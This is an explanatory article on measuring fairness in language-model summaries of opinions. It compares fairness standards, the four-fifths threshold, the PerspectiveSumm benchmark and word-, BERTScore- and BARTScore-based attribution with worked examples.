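# Fairness in Summaries of Diverse Perspectives: Separating Real Bias from the Effects of Length, Source Mix and Temperature

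## What it means for a summary to represent a group

Fairness in summarisation concerns whether a summary of many people's opinions gives each group of people due weight. The question predates today's language models, but it has become more pressing now that companies and public bodies use them to condense reviews, consultation responses and debates that few people have time to read in full. Researchers usually compare the share of the source text that a group wrote with the share of the summary that reflects what it wrote. If the group's share of the summary is well below its share of the source, they count the summary as unfair.

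Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* with four Amazon reviews of a chair. In the two positive reviews, a buyer setting up a home shop thought the chair was good for the price, and a caregiver found that it helped with grooming. In the two negative reviews, one buyer complained of a smell that filled the room, and the other wrote that the red chair was closer to neon orange, the footrest was unstable, the quality was poor, and they had paid shipping to return it.

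An early GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI condensed these reviews into four sentences. Two recommend the chair for home shops and praise its price and its usefulness to caregivers and elderly people. The other two mention complaints about the smell and doubts about the quality. The summary omits the colour, the footrest and the return. Zhang and colleagues judge it unfair because it gives the positive reviews more space and leaves out some of the critical points.

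How unfair the summary is depends on what one counts. The negative reviews get 20 of its 48 words, or 42%. They get only about 29% of its separate points, since it makes about five points of praise (home shops, price, function, caregivers, elderly people) and two of criticism. Neither count reflects the wording, which attributes the complaints to "some reviewers" when half of all the reviewers complained.

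In this field, a *group* is the set of people or texts that share a value of some attribute, such as negative reviewers, women who tweet about a drug, or speakers from one party. Its *source share* is the fraction of the source text that comes from it. Zhang and colleagues measure this in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, so people who write more add more to their group's share. The *summary share* is the fraction of the summary's content attributable to the group. This is harder to establish because a model rephrases and merges the source texts. For example, if happy and unhappy buyers both call a chair cheap, the word "cheap" in the summary belongs to both groups. Comparing the two shares also assumes ratio fairness, the standard that they should match. Under a rival standard, every group should get equal space in the summary.

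The separate points in the chair summary are *content units*, the smallest pieces of a summary that state one fact or opinion. A sentence that praises both price and function contains two. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to split summary sentences into single facts, partly because one sentence often combines material from several documents. Real opinions cannot always be split so cleanly. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes an attempt to extract countable problems and solutions from 2,477 comments on government efficiency. The comments held too much context and nuance to be divided this way, so the team labelled them by theme instead.

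### Three explanations of a bad score

Zhang and colleagues tested nine language models on six collections of opinions. They counted a summary as unfair if any group's share of the summary fell below 80% of its share of the source. On Amazon reviews, where the groups were the five star ratings, about three in four of GPT-4's summaries were unfair by this measure. The models date from 2023, so the figure is no guide to how current models perform. Such figures are also hard to interpret, because the study found that scores changed with factors that have no obvious connection to prejudice.

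The *decoding temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of each next word is, affected the results. At zero the model always takes the likeliest word, and at higher settings it takes less likely words more often. When GPT-3.5 summarised tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, grouped by the author's gender, fewer summaries failed at higher temperatures. Three-sentence summaries also scored better than one-sentence summaries, even though what a model learned about men and women in training doesn't change with the length a user asks for. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also varied considerably with the proportion of the source text that men had written. People did no better than the models, and more than nine in ten human-written summaries of Amazon reviews failed.

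The score may be bad no matter who wrote the summary. Suppose four people review a kettle, two for and two against, and each makes one point. A *neutral summariser* picks content without regard to group, so it draws from these points at random. If it draws two, both come from the same side one time in three, and the other side gets nothing. If it draws three, the split is always two to one, so one side has a third of the summary but half of the source, and every summary fails the 80% test. The draw is unbiased, so these bad scores come from applying the measure to a summary with very few slots.

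Li and colleagues provide a rough check on how much this matters in practice. They scored summaries that they had assembled by pulling sentences at random from the source, using a measure on which 0 means equal coverage of every group and higher numbers mean less fairness. On Amazon reviews the random summaries scored 0.062 and GPT-4's scored 0.079. Most of GPT-4's apparent unfairness there is no greater than what random selection produces. On news articles grouped by their stance for or against a subject, however, random selection scored 0.018 and GPT-4 scored 0.118, and chance looks like a poor explanation of a difference that large. (The comparison is rough because a copied sentence and a rephrased one can differ in how many source documents they match.)

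A different possibility is *majority amplification*, in which the model gives whichever group is larger more than its share of the source. Suppose a council asks residents about closing Mill Street to cars. Eighty write in favour and twenty against, all at the same length, and the summary gives the opponents 5% of its content, though they wrote 20% of the source. On Bridge Street, eighty write against closure and twenty in favour, and the supporters get 5%. Taken together, the two summaries favour neither supporters nor opponents of closure, but each underrepresents the smaller group. Over many summaries, a neutral summariser would give the twenty about a fifth of the content on average.

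There is some evidence of a similar pattern in models newer than GPT-4. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) benchmarked 18 models, including GPT-5. It collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Its scoring model, trained on human ratings, then estimated how well each summary captured each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and by about 0.02 on an open-ended question about AI. When the minority was instead identified by software that picked out unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size as this second minority had gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the group's small size alone does not explain the result.

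That control makes it unlikely that the measure itself produced the effect, but it does not show what the models were responding to. Many self-described minority members wrote that they were unsure, and a vague opinion is hard to represent no matter how many people hold it. An unusual opinion is also not quite the same as the opinion of a small group.

*Group-specific bias* is probably what most people mean when they call a model biased. A particular group is underrepresented whether it is large or small. Suppose a model summarises posts about an election. In a batch where right-leaning posts make up 30% of the text, they get 20% of the summary. In a batch where they make up 70%, they get 55%. Being in the majority did not help them, whereas it did help the supporters of closing Mill Street.

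In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise European Parliament debates. The summaries represented left-of-centre parties better than others, mainly because of omissions and much less because of distortion. But the summaries also tended to omit speeches from the middle of a debate, and they were less faithful to speakers who did not use English. A party whose members often speak mid-debate could therefore be underrepresented for reasons unrelated to its politics.

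Neither a single lopsided summary nor a count of them can show which explanation is right. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical systems. One produces summaries that mostly lean towards negative reviews, while the other's summaries lean towards negative and positive reviews equally often. The individual summaries may be equally lopsided in both cases, so the two systems can have about the same average score per summary, even though only the first tends to favour one side. GPT-4's failure rate of three in four is an average of this kind, so it is compatible with any of the three explanations or a mixture of them.

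### Why neglect of small groups is a real harm

Majority amplification depends on the source mix, but unlike the effect in the kettle reviews, it would remain under better measurement, so it is not an artefact. The summary gives the twenty opponents on Mill Street only a quarter of their due share, and a councillor who reads only the summary will underestimate the opposition. Supporters would lose the same share if they were the minority, but the opponents are still underrepresented.

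Real groups don't switch between being large and small as freely as groups in invented examples do. Wheelchair users, for example, are likely to be a small share of respondents to almost any transport consultation. A model that underrepresents whichever group is small will underrepresent them nearly every time, and for them the result is much the same as a bias against wheelchair users. The distinction still matters when fixing the model, because a correction in favour of one named group would do nothing for the next small group.

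A summary has to drop something, and for some purposes rare opinions seem the sensible thing to drop. A person choosing a kettle mostly wants to know what usually goes wrong with it. The case for dropping rare opinions is much weaker in a public consultation, which is not a vote. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which covers a tool that has analysed 200,000 responses, gives two reasons for caution about theme counts. Respondents generally select themselves, so the frequency of a theme does not show how common a view is among the public. A more common theme is also not necessarily more influential for a policy decision. One resident who points out that Mill Street is the only ambulance route may matter more than fifty who like the idea of closing it. The Department designed its tool to extract rare themes, which it calls "golden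 insights", alongside the main ones.

### Where this matters

The usual harm from a skewed summary of product reviews is a bad purchase. A skewed summary of a parliamentary debate matters more, because few citizens read the transcripts and a summary that omits a speaker may be all that a voter sees. In a consultation, the officials who decide can end up reading only the summary and not the residents' responses. Governments already use language models for this work. The UK government has a tool for analysing consultation responses, and teams can join a waitlist ahead of a full cross-government rollout planned for 2027 (*Consult*, 2026).

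The UK's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) has funded trials of PlanAI, a tool that summarises responses to consultations on local plans, the documents that guide development in an area. Greater Cambridge's planning service developed the tool with the University of Liverpool, and MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes how it was extended to five more authorities. One of them, Greenwich, had three months to process 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and revise its plan. In the initial trial, the tool cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, but some authorities later spent two to three weeks redacting responses, formatting data and repeating runs.

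MHCLG describes the output as an impartial account of all responses, with no weighting of views. One would have to test whether it is impartial between groups. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations* reports a trial on three live consultations, in which the tool's summaries did not differ significantly in quality from planning officers' summaries. But the trial compared summaries of individual submissions, so it cannot show whether a group keeps its share once the tool combines many submissions into one report.

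Some of the combined reports at first did not show how many responses raised each issue, and the tool needed adjusting. Without those numbers, a reader cannot tell whether a paragraph represents three residents or three hundred, and so cannot compare the summary with each issue's share of the responses. Planners in Greater Cambridge still read every submission themselves, so they can check the summary against the submissions, which someone with only the summary cannot do.

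## Choosing the standard a summary is held to

Calling a summary unfair requires some idea of what a fair one would contain. Suppose a kettle has a hundred reviews of equal length, 80 positive and 20 negative, and a model summarises them in ten content units, each either positive or negative. Ratio fairness requires eight positive units and two negative, while equal fairness requires five of each. Measurement cannot settle which standard is right, because the disagreement is about what the summary is for.

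Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, set out both standards for programs that summarise by copying a selection of the original texts. They compared tweets by different groups and found them similar in quality, judged by the number of informative words and the overlap with human-made summaries. They also found that the groups mostly expressed different opinions. If the tweets are equally good, quality is no reason to favour one group, and leaving out a group with different opinions means readers miss those opinions.

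That argument can support equal fairness if the aim is to treat groups equally, or ratio fairness if the aim is to treat individual texts equally, so that a tweet's chance of selection doesn't depend on who wrote it. Dash and colleagues endorse neither standard, and they expect different applications to need different ones.

An argument for ratio fairness is that it gives every reviewer an equal chance of being represented. If the summary of the kettle reviews has eight positive units and two negative ones, each reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of supplying a unit. With five of each, a negative reviewer has a one-in-four chance and a positive reviewer has a one-in-sixteen chance. Zhang and colleagues used ratio fairness in their experiments on the simpler grounds that a summary should compress its source while keeping the source's distribution of views. The weakness of this standard is that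 the summary inherits any imbalance in the source, including any caused by respondents selecting themselves.

Equal fairness suits a reader who wants to understand each side of an argument and doesn't much care how many people hold each view. But the result depends heavily on how the groups are defined. If the 20 negative kettle reviews are split into one-star and two-star groups while the positive ones stay together, the share of the summary due to negative reviews rises from half to two thirds. Under ratio fairness, their share would stay at 20%. Giving each side equal space can also mislead a reader into thinking that buyers were evenly divided.

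A real summary can underrepresent different groups under ratio fairness and equal fairness. Dash and colleagues ran eight older summarisers on 4,037 tweets about Claritin, 62% of them by women. One summariser, SumBasic, which selects texts by the frequency of their words, picked 27 tweets by women and 23 by men. Women were underrepresented by ratio fairness, because their 54% of the summary was less than their share of the source, while men were underrepresented by equal fairness, because their 46% was less than half. Someone who wanted to show bias against either sex could have done so by choosing the standard after seeing the summary.

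### The four-fifths rule

A summary rarely matches a target exactly, so an auditor needs to decide how large a shortfall to tolerate. The usual threshold of 0.8 comes from hiring guidelines issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a US federal agency. A group's selection rate is the fraction of its applicants who are hired, and enforcement agencies generally treat a rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). If a firm hires half of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the threshold.

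Dash and colleagues applied this to summaries as a standard of "no adverse impact", under which the fraction of a group's texts that reach the summary should be at least 80% of the highest fraction for any group. Zhang and colleagues' 80% test measures a group only against its own share of the source, regardless of how well other groups did.

The difference matters even with two groups. Suppose the kettle summary has seven positive units and three negative ones. Positive reviewers have 70% of the summary, which is more than four fifths of their 80% source share (64%), so the summary passes Zhang and colleagues' test. But if each unit counts as one selected review, 8.75% of positive reviews are selected (seven of 80) and 15% of negative ones (three of 20). The lower rate is only 58% of the higher one, so the same summary has an adverse impact on positive reviewers.

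| Positive and negative units | Ratio fairness with 0.8 tolerance | No adverse impact | Equal fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 8 and 2 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 7 and 3 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 5 and 5 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

In a summary long enough for finer divisions, the negative reviews could make up 16% to 36% of the content and still pass Zhang and colleagues' test. Under the no-adverse-impact test, the range is roughly 17% to 24%. The two tests are about equally strict when the small group is underrepresented, but the first is much more lenient when it is overrepresented. That may satisfy an auditor who mainly worries that minorities will disappear, but it should not satisfy one looking for bias in either direction.

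With three or more groups, the "no adverse impact" test can flag a group that is over-represented in the summary. Dash and colleagues also summarised 2,120 tweets about the 2016 US election, of which 31% favoured the Democrats and 7% were neutral. A method called LSA gave pro-Democratic tweets 40% of its 50-tweet summary. The test still flagged them as adversely affected, because LSA had picked 3.9% of the neutral tweets (six of 153) and only 3.0% of the pro-Democratic ones. If it had picked five neutral tweets and one more pro-Republican tweet, the pro-Democratic tweets would have passed comfortably.

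The employment guidelines address this problem. A difference larger than one fifth may not be adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, in which case the agencies may look at results over a longer period. A smaller difference may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. An employer whose procedure falls short can still defend it by validating it, which broadly means showing that it selects for something the job requires. In its original setting, then, the four-fifths rule is a guide to when an agency should look harder, whereas a summary that misses the 0.8 threshold is labeled unfair without further review.

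Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to this kind of borrowing in algorithmic fairness generally. They argue that researchers have taken one part of the law on disparate impact, turned it into a free-standing metric and built it into popular software toolkits without the legal nuances. They also think the metric implies something about what people ought to do that the original rule did not. The objection applies fairly strongly to summaries, where there are no applicants or jobs and a "selection" may be a clause that merges six reviews.

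The rule's official standing is now in doubt as well. The law firm Felhaber's report *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* describes a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 against the 1978 guidelines, which the department said had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action to rescind parts of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The constitutional question does not affect whether 0.8 suits summaries, but anyone who uses the figure needs a better reason than its legal origin.

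Zhang and colleagues treat the threshold as adjustable. They suggest 0.8 or higher where fairness must be strict, as with the opinions of two political parties, and a lower threshold for product reviews. Where each group need only appear, they propose a threshold of zero. As they define the test, however, zero would also pass a summary that leaves a group out, so the threshold would have to be slightly higher. They still used 0.8 for Amazon reviews, so GPT-4's high failure rate there reflects a stricter standard than they thought product reviews needed.

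### When one side repeats itself

Ratio fairness has a deeper problem that no threshold can fix. People who agree often make the same point, which a summary should include only once.

Li and colleagues give an example in which 67% of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss two topics, A and B. The other 33% are negative and spread evenly over four topics, D, E, F and G. A summary that mentions A and B once each can include only one of the four complaints if it is to match the two-to-one split in the source. A summary that includes all four complaints would need eight positive points, so it would have to praise A and B four times each. Ratio fairness therefore rewards summaries that either repeat praise or omit complaints.

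An alternative standard, equal coverage, is based on how many reviews a summary reflects. A statement that the kettle boils quickly covers every review that says so, whether there are two or fifty. Under equal coverage, a summary sentence should be as likely to cover a review from one group as a review from another.

Under equal coverage, the right split between the 80 positive and 20 negative kettle reviews therefore depends on how repetitive each side is. Suppose, for simplicity, that each review makes one point and each of the ten units states a different point.

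| Reviews making each positive point | Reviews making each negative point | Split that gives equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 positive, 2 negative |
| 8 | 2 | 5 positive, 5 negative |
| 16 | 1 | 2 positive, 8 negative |

In the bottom row, two units of praise cover 32 of the 80 positive reviews, and eight complaints cover eight of the 20 negative ones, so coverage is 40% for both groups. The summary scores very badly on ratio fairness, because the negative reviews have four times their source share. The two standards agree only when a typical point is made by the same number of people on both sides. Small groups with varied concerns do much better under equal coverage.

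Li and colleagues tested the two standards against human judgement. They took 25 GPT-3.5 summaries of Amazon reviews on which the two measures disagreed, and three crowdworkers rated each summary as fair or as leaning to one side. The ratings matched equal coverage in 17 cases and ratio fairness in eight. This gives some support to equal coverage, but the raters had first read the reviews and listed every unique opinion. A repeated point appears only once in such a list, so making it may well have inclined them to judge a summary by how much of the list it included. The result could also reflect the scoring model that Li and colleagues used to estimate each group's share, rather than ratio fairness itself.

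A defender of ratio fairness can reply that how common an opinion is counts as information. Someone who read the summary with two points of praise and eight complaints would probably conclude that the kettle is bad, even though four in five buyers liked it. Equal coverage discounts repetition, but repetition is how a shopper can tell that quick boiling is a dependable feature and the faulty lid was one person's bad luck.

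Li and colleagues partly answer this by noting that language models can put prevalence into words. "Most reviewers liked the kettle" gives the proportion in five words and leaves the rest of the summary for the complaints. This is a good argument against using space as the only signal of how common a view is. But equal coverage still isn't sufficient, because a summary could cover both sides equally and misstate how many people were on each, for example by saying "most" instead of "a few". The score doesn't directly check for this error, because it depends on whether each review, taken alone, supports a statement in the summary.

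The choice then depends largely on whether the summary gives reliable numbers for how common each view is. If it does, there is little reason to make the space given to each view proportional as well. A consultation report that lists each distinct point with a count of responses serves both the majority and the minority. Without numbers, readers have little besides space to judge how common a view is, so ratio fairness is the safer standard.

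### What readers judge fair

All these standards are based on the people who wrote the source. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) asked whether readers see fairness in the same way. They built 15-tweet summaries with known imbalances from two sets of 50 tweets. The election set had 17 pro-Democratic, 17 pro-Republican and 16 neutral tweets, and its summaries ranged from twelve pro-Democratic tweets and no pro-Republican ones to the reverse. The other set, about the MeToo movement against sexual harassment, had 25 tweets by men and 25 by women, and its summaries included between zero and fourteen tweets by men.

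Six readers, who didn't know who had written the tweets, listed the distinct opinions in each set and then rated every summary from very fair to very unfair. For the election tweets, most readers rated the politically lopsided summaries very unfair and the balanced ones very fair. For the MeToo tweets, the ratings were unrelated to the balance of men and women. When the readers gave reasons, they mostly cited how well the summary represented the opinions.

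This is probably because a reader can recognize a pro-Trump tweet from its text but often cannot tell whether a man or a woman wrote a tweet. Shandilya and colleagues also had the readers score how well each summary represented each opinion. The more uneven these scores were, the more readers called the summary very unfair, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.94. The same six people made both sets of judgements, so some of that correlation comes from people being consistent with their own scores.

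The study's results are a reason to check, before an audit, whether the chosen groups differ in what they say. If they don't, a skewed summary may still be unfair to the writers who lost exposure, but it will not give readers a distorted picture of opinion. The results cannot be used to choose between ratio fairness and equal fairness, because the source groups differed in size by at most one tweet, so the two standards required practically the same summary. They also cannot be used to settle the argument over repetition, because Shandilya and colleagues had removed near-duplicate tweets.

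### Settling the disagreement before writing

The more recent *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) resolves conflicting views with a formula instead of leaving them to the model that writes the summary. It uses film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where about 40% of films had critics who openly contradicted each other on some aspect. One language model reads each review and records whether the critic liked each of seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing. The formula combines these records into a single verdict on each aspect, and a language model then turns the verdicts into prose.

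The formula picks the set of verdicts with the smallest total disagreement with the critics. When each critic's opinion of an aspect is simply positive or negative, this amounts to a majority vote on that aspect, although Aghaebe and colleagues present the formula as a compromise that avoids collapsing disagreement by majority vote. If 80 critics like the script and 20 dislike it, a positive verdict disagrees with 20 of them and a negative verdict with 80, so the positive verdict wins. It would also win at 51 to 49, and only an exact tie produces a mixed verdict.

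A minority view can still appear in the summary if nobody contradicts it, because the formula counts only the critics who mention a given aspect. In the kettle example, if one reviewer complained about the lid and the other 99 didn't mention it, that complaint would become the summary's verdict on the lid. But where the two sides discuss the same features, the summary would leave out the 20 negative reviewers' views and fail every standard discussed above.

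The results are still good for small models. Aghaebe and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the summaries on several criteria, including prevalence calibration, which measures whether a summary implies a consensus that doesn't exist or exaggerates minority views. When Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters, merged the reviews as it wrote, it scored 1.3 out of 10, and some of its output wasn't a summary. With the verdicts supplied, it scored 6.6. GPT-5 did slightly worse with the verdicts than without them, at 6.2 against 6.8, and its score for expressing disagreement between reviewers fell from 6.7 to 5.1. These drops would be expected if majority verdicts discard disagreement that a capable model would have reported.

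The weakness is in the formula, which one could change while keeping the separate step. If the merged record kept the proportions for each aspect, say 80% positive and 20% negative on the script, the model would have the information to write "most critics", and an auditor could check the record before reading the summary.

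## Measuring how much of a summary belongs to each group

All of these standards require an estimate of how much of the summary came from each group. An auditor can count tweets that a summariser copied whole, but needs a method to attribute sentences that a language model wrote itself. The available methods give different estimates, and these often differ by more than the scores of the models being compared.

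### The PerspectiveSumm benchmark

Zhang and colleagues combined their six collections of opinions into a benchmark called PerspectiveSumm. Two contain tweets, one about Claritin and the other about the 2016 US election, and two contain reviews, from Yelp and Amazon. The other two contain transcripts of oral arguments at the US Supreme Court and of Intelligence Squared, a series of public debates. The nine models were three of OpenAI's GPT models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Stanford's Alpaca, Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude Instant.

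Zhang and colleagues built each input in the Claritin set by fixing the number of tweets and the proportion written by men, then randomly sampling tweets to match. They repeated this with other numbers and proportions until they had 1,350 inputs. They shuffled the tweets and did not tell the model who had written which, so it could respond to an author's gender only through a tweet's content or wording.

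This design makes it easy to vary the mix of men and women, but the groups are hard to tell apart. In one input, a man and a woman both tweeted the same pun about Claritin-D, a version of the drug with a decongestant. A summary clause saying that people joke about the drug would reflect both tweets.

In the court and debate transcripts, each speaker counts as a group, including the moderator and the judge who opens the session. A summary that skips the moderator's welcome therefore underrepresents the moderator. Few readers would object to that omission, so a high failure rate on these two sets is weak evidence of unfairness.

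Zhang and colleagues call the percentage of summaries that fail their 80% test the *Binary Unfair Rate*, or BUR. GPT-4's BUR was 39% on Yelp, 66% on Claritin, 75% on Amazon, 80% on the election tweets, 88% on the debates and 97% on the court transcripts. The number of groups probably accounts for some of this range, since a summary fails if any one group falls short. Claritin has two groups and a court transcript has up to ten. The models themselves differed much less. On Claritin, the eight that Zhang and colleagues tested had rates between 62% and 68%. (Claude Instant summarised only the full-length transcripts.)

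### Matching words and matching meanings

Those rates are averages over three attribution methods. The simplest is word matching, in which a program looks up each word of the summary in the source and assigns it to every group that used it.

Zhang and colleagues published data that include reviews of small snack bags. One reviewer gave three stars because the bags were too small for most uses, and everyone else gave five. The three-star review has about 13% of the words. Suppose a summary contains the sentence "These small snack bags are great". It expresses only the five-star reviewers' opinion, but four of its six words ("these", "small", "snack" and "bags") appear in both groups' reviews. If each shared word counts once for each group, the three-star reviewer gets four counts out of ten, or 40% of the sentence.

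Zhang and colleagues also tried sequences of two and three words, which would be more distinctive, but over 80% of the samples then had no overlap between summary and source.

The other two methods compare meanings. Each scores how similar the summary is to everything one group wrote, does the same for the other groups, and converts the scores into shares. BERTScore pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text, using the numerical representations that the language model BERT gives to words in context. BARTScore measures how likely the model BART would be to produce the summary if given the group's text.

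The conversion uses a formula called the softmax. If $s_k$ is the similarity score of group $k$, its summary share $y_k$ is

$$y_k = \frac{e^{s_k/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/0.1}}$$

The figure 0.1 controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the shares. It is also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to the decoding temperature of the model that wrote the summary. If two groups' BERTScores are 0.85 and 0.83, their shares are 55% and 45%. BARTScore uses a different scale, based on log probabilities, and scores of −2.9 and −3.1 would give shares of 88% and 12%.

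Under this formula, two groups that are equally similar to the summary get half of it each, even if one of them wrote 80% of the source. The larger group would then fail the 80% test, because it needs at least 64%. To pass, its score has to be about 0.06 higher than the smaller group's. More text offers more chances of a match, but there is no reason to expect this to raise the score by the right amount.

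The choice of method has a large effect on the results. The table gives the BUR of the same GPT-3.5 summaries under each.

| Source | Groups | Word matching | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin tweets | 2 genders | 51.11 | 68.22 | 73.56 |
| Election tweets | 3 political positions | 72.67 | 80.37 | 91.11 |
| Yelp reviews | 3 sentiments | 21.80 | 33.80 | 60.33 |
| Amazon reviews | 5 star ratings | 63.13 | 71.20 | 93.33 |
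| Supreme Court | 3 to 10 speakers | 96.84 | 92.93 | 100.00 |
| Intelligence Squared | 2 to 10 speakers | 72.48 | 86.77 | 94.30 |

On Claritin, changing the method of attributing words to groups moves GPT-3.5's score by 22 percentage points, while changing the model moves the average score by about six. On Yelp, GPT-3.5's summaries are unfair about one time in five under one method and three times in five under another.

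This matters more because the methods don't all rank summarisers in the same order. On the election tweets, GPT-4 had a smaller share of unfair summaries than GPT-3.5 by word matching (66% against 73%) but a larger share by BARTScore (95% against 91%). The comparison with human writers also depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues compared 100 human-written summaries of reviews with GPT-3.5's. On Yelp, people looked far less fair than GPT-3.5 by word matching, with 68% of their summaries rated unfair against 21%. They looked fairer by BARTScore, with 56% rated unfair against 64%.

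Averaging the three methods gives a single number but does not show which one is right. *Less Is More?* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) still used this average, with the same published code, to test whether removing some of a model's parameters makes its summaries less fair.

### Words that both groups use

Zhang and colleagues let a word belong to several groups. They do not specify in their description whether to count the word in full for each group or divide it among them, and this choice can change whether a summary passes the fairness test.

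This example is an illustration, not one of the paper's results. Suppose the majority wrote 80% of the source and the minority 20%. In a 100-word summary, 60 words occur in both groups' texts. The other 40 are distinctive and split in proportion to the source, with 32 from the majority and eight from the minority, so the summary is about as proportional as a summary can be. If each shared word counts in full for both groups, the majority has 92 counts and the minority 68. The majority's share is 92 out of 160, or 57.5%. That is below the 64% it needs, so the summary is judged unfair to the majority despite being proportional.

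Now suppose all 40 distinctive words come from the majority and none from the minority. The table compares the two summaries under three ways of counting the shared words.

| Treatment of a shared word | Majority's share, proportional summary | Majority's share, minority's distinctive words missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count it in full for both groups | 57.5%: fails | 62.5%: fails |
| Give half to each group | 62%: fails | 70%: passes |
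| Divide it by source share | 80%: passes | 88%: fails |

Only the last treatment gives sensible results. Counting in full fails the second summary too, but for the wrong reason, because the majority is again underrepresented. Giving half to each group fails the good summary and passes the bad one.

Sixty shared words in a hundred is plausible unless common words like "the" and "is" are removed before matching. With an 80/20 source, a proportional summary fails once about 36% of its words are shared if each shared word counts in full for both groups, or about 53% if it counts as half for each.

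If the two groups wrote equal amounts, a proportional summary splits evenly under all three treatments and passes. But shared words hide real imbalance. If 70 of a summary's 100 words are shared and the other 30 come from men, counting the shared words in full for both groups gives women 41% of the summary. They need only 40%, so the summary passes even though it contains no words distinctive of the women's tweets.

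Word matching therefore tends to move the groups' shares towards equality regardless of the source, and the softmax can do the same when groups write about similar things. This would make scores worse for uneven sources even if the summariser had no preference. Zhang and colleagues have published their code and the summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, so anyone can rescore the summaries using shared words divided by source share.

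### From shares to scores

BUR records only whether a summary fails. Zhang and colleagues define three more scores that describe how badly it fails and which groups are underrepresented. A summary fails if $y_k < \tau x_k$ for at least one of the $r$ groups, where $x_k$ is group $k$'s share of the source, $y_k$ is its share of the summary and $\tau$ is the threshold, usually 0.8.

The *Unfair Error Rate* (UER) is the average shortfall across groups, with a group that has its full share or more counting as zero:

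$$\text{UER} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \max(0,\; x_k - y_k)$$

If the source is 80% positive and 20% negative, and the summary is 90% positive and 10% negative, the shortfalls are zero and 10 percentage points, so the UER is 5.

UER can mislead when comparing datasets because it is divided by the number of groups. GPT-3.5's total shortfall (UER times the number of groups) was about 29 points of the summary on Amazon and 18 on Claritin. Its average UER was nevertheless lower on Amazon, at 5.8 compared with 9.2, because Amazon has five groups and Claritin has two. The same division explains how Claude Instant could have a BUR of 100% on the full debate transcripts and a UER of only 2.4.

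The *Area Under Curve* (AUC) removes the need to choose a threshold. It is the average BUR over all thresholds from zero to one:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{BUR}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

A single summary fails at every threshold above the lowest ratio of summary share to source share, so its AUC is the proportion of due share that the worst-treated group has lost. In the example, the negative reviews have half of their due share, so the summary fails at every threshold above 0.5 and its AUC is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues approximate AUC with ten thresholds. AUC is more informative than BUR when nearly every summary fails. On the Supreme Court transcripts, GPT-3.5's BUR was between 93% and 100% under all three methods, but its AUC was 25% by word matching and 42% by BARTScore. This means the worst-treated speaker lost about a quarter of their due share as measured by word matching, and about two fifths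 as measured by BARTScore.

*Second-Order Fairness* (SOF) measures how unevenly the shortfalls fall on different groups. If $u_k$ is the shortfall of group $k$ and $\bar{u}$ is the average shortfall, then

$$\text{SOF} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} |u_k - \bar{u}|$$

A low value means that all groups fall short by about the same amount. For one summary with two groups, SOF always equals UER, because when one group falls short the other has a surplus, and so a shortfall of zero. SOF becomes useful only when each group's shortfalls are first averaged over the whole dataset, as Zhang and colleagues explain they do in a footnote to the first version of their paper.

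By word matching, GPT-3.5's Claritin summaries had a BUR of 51%, a UER of 7.53 and an SOF of 0.17. With two groups, that means average shortfalls of about 7.7 points for one gender and 7.4 for the other. About half of the summaries were counted as unfair, yet men and women were underrepresented by almost the same amount overall. This is hard to reconcile with a bias against either gender on this dataset, but it is compatible with neglect of whichever gender is smaller in a given input, and with measurement error.

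### Measuring coverage instead of shares

Li and colleagues' equal coverage standard avoids this division problem because a sentence that reflects both sides can count fully for both. Their score for a single summary, also called *Equal Coverage*, takes four steps to calculate.

First, GPT-3.5 splits the summary into single facts. When facts imply each other with a probability above 0.95, the program treats them as repeats and keeps only one, so that repeating a point can't improve the summary's score.

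Next, the program cuts each source document into chunks of up to 100 words and passes every chunk-fact pair to a textual entailment model. A chunk *entails* a fact if someone who accepted the chunk would have to accept the fact, and the model estimates the probability of this. The highest probability among a document's chunks is the degree to which the summary fact covers that document.

Averaging these probabilities over all the facts and all the documents in group $k$ gives the group's coverage, $c_k$. Averaging over every document gives the overall coverage, $c$. With $K$ groups, the score is the average gap between the two:

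$$\text{Equal Coverage} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |c - c_k|$$

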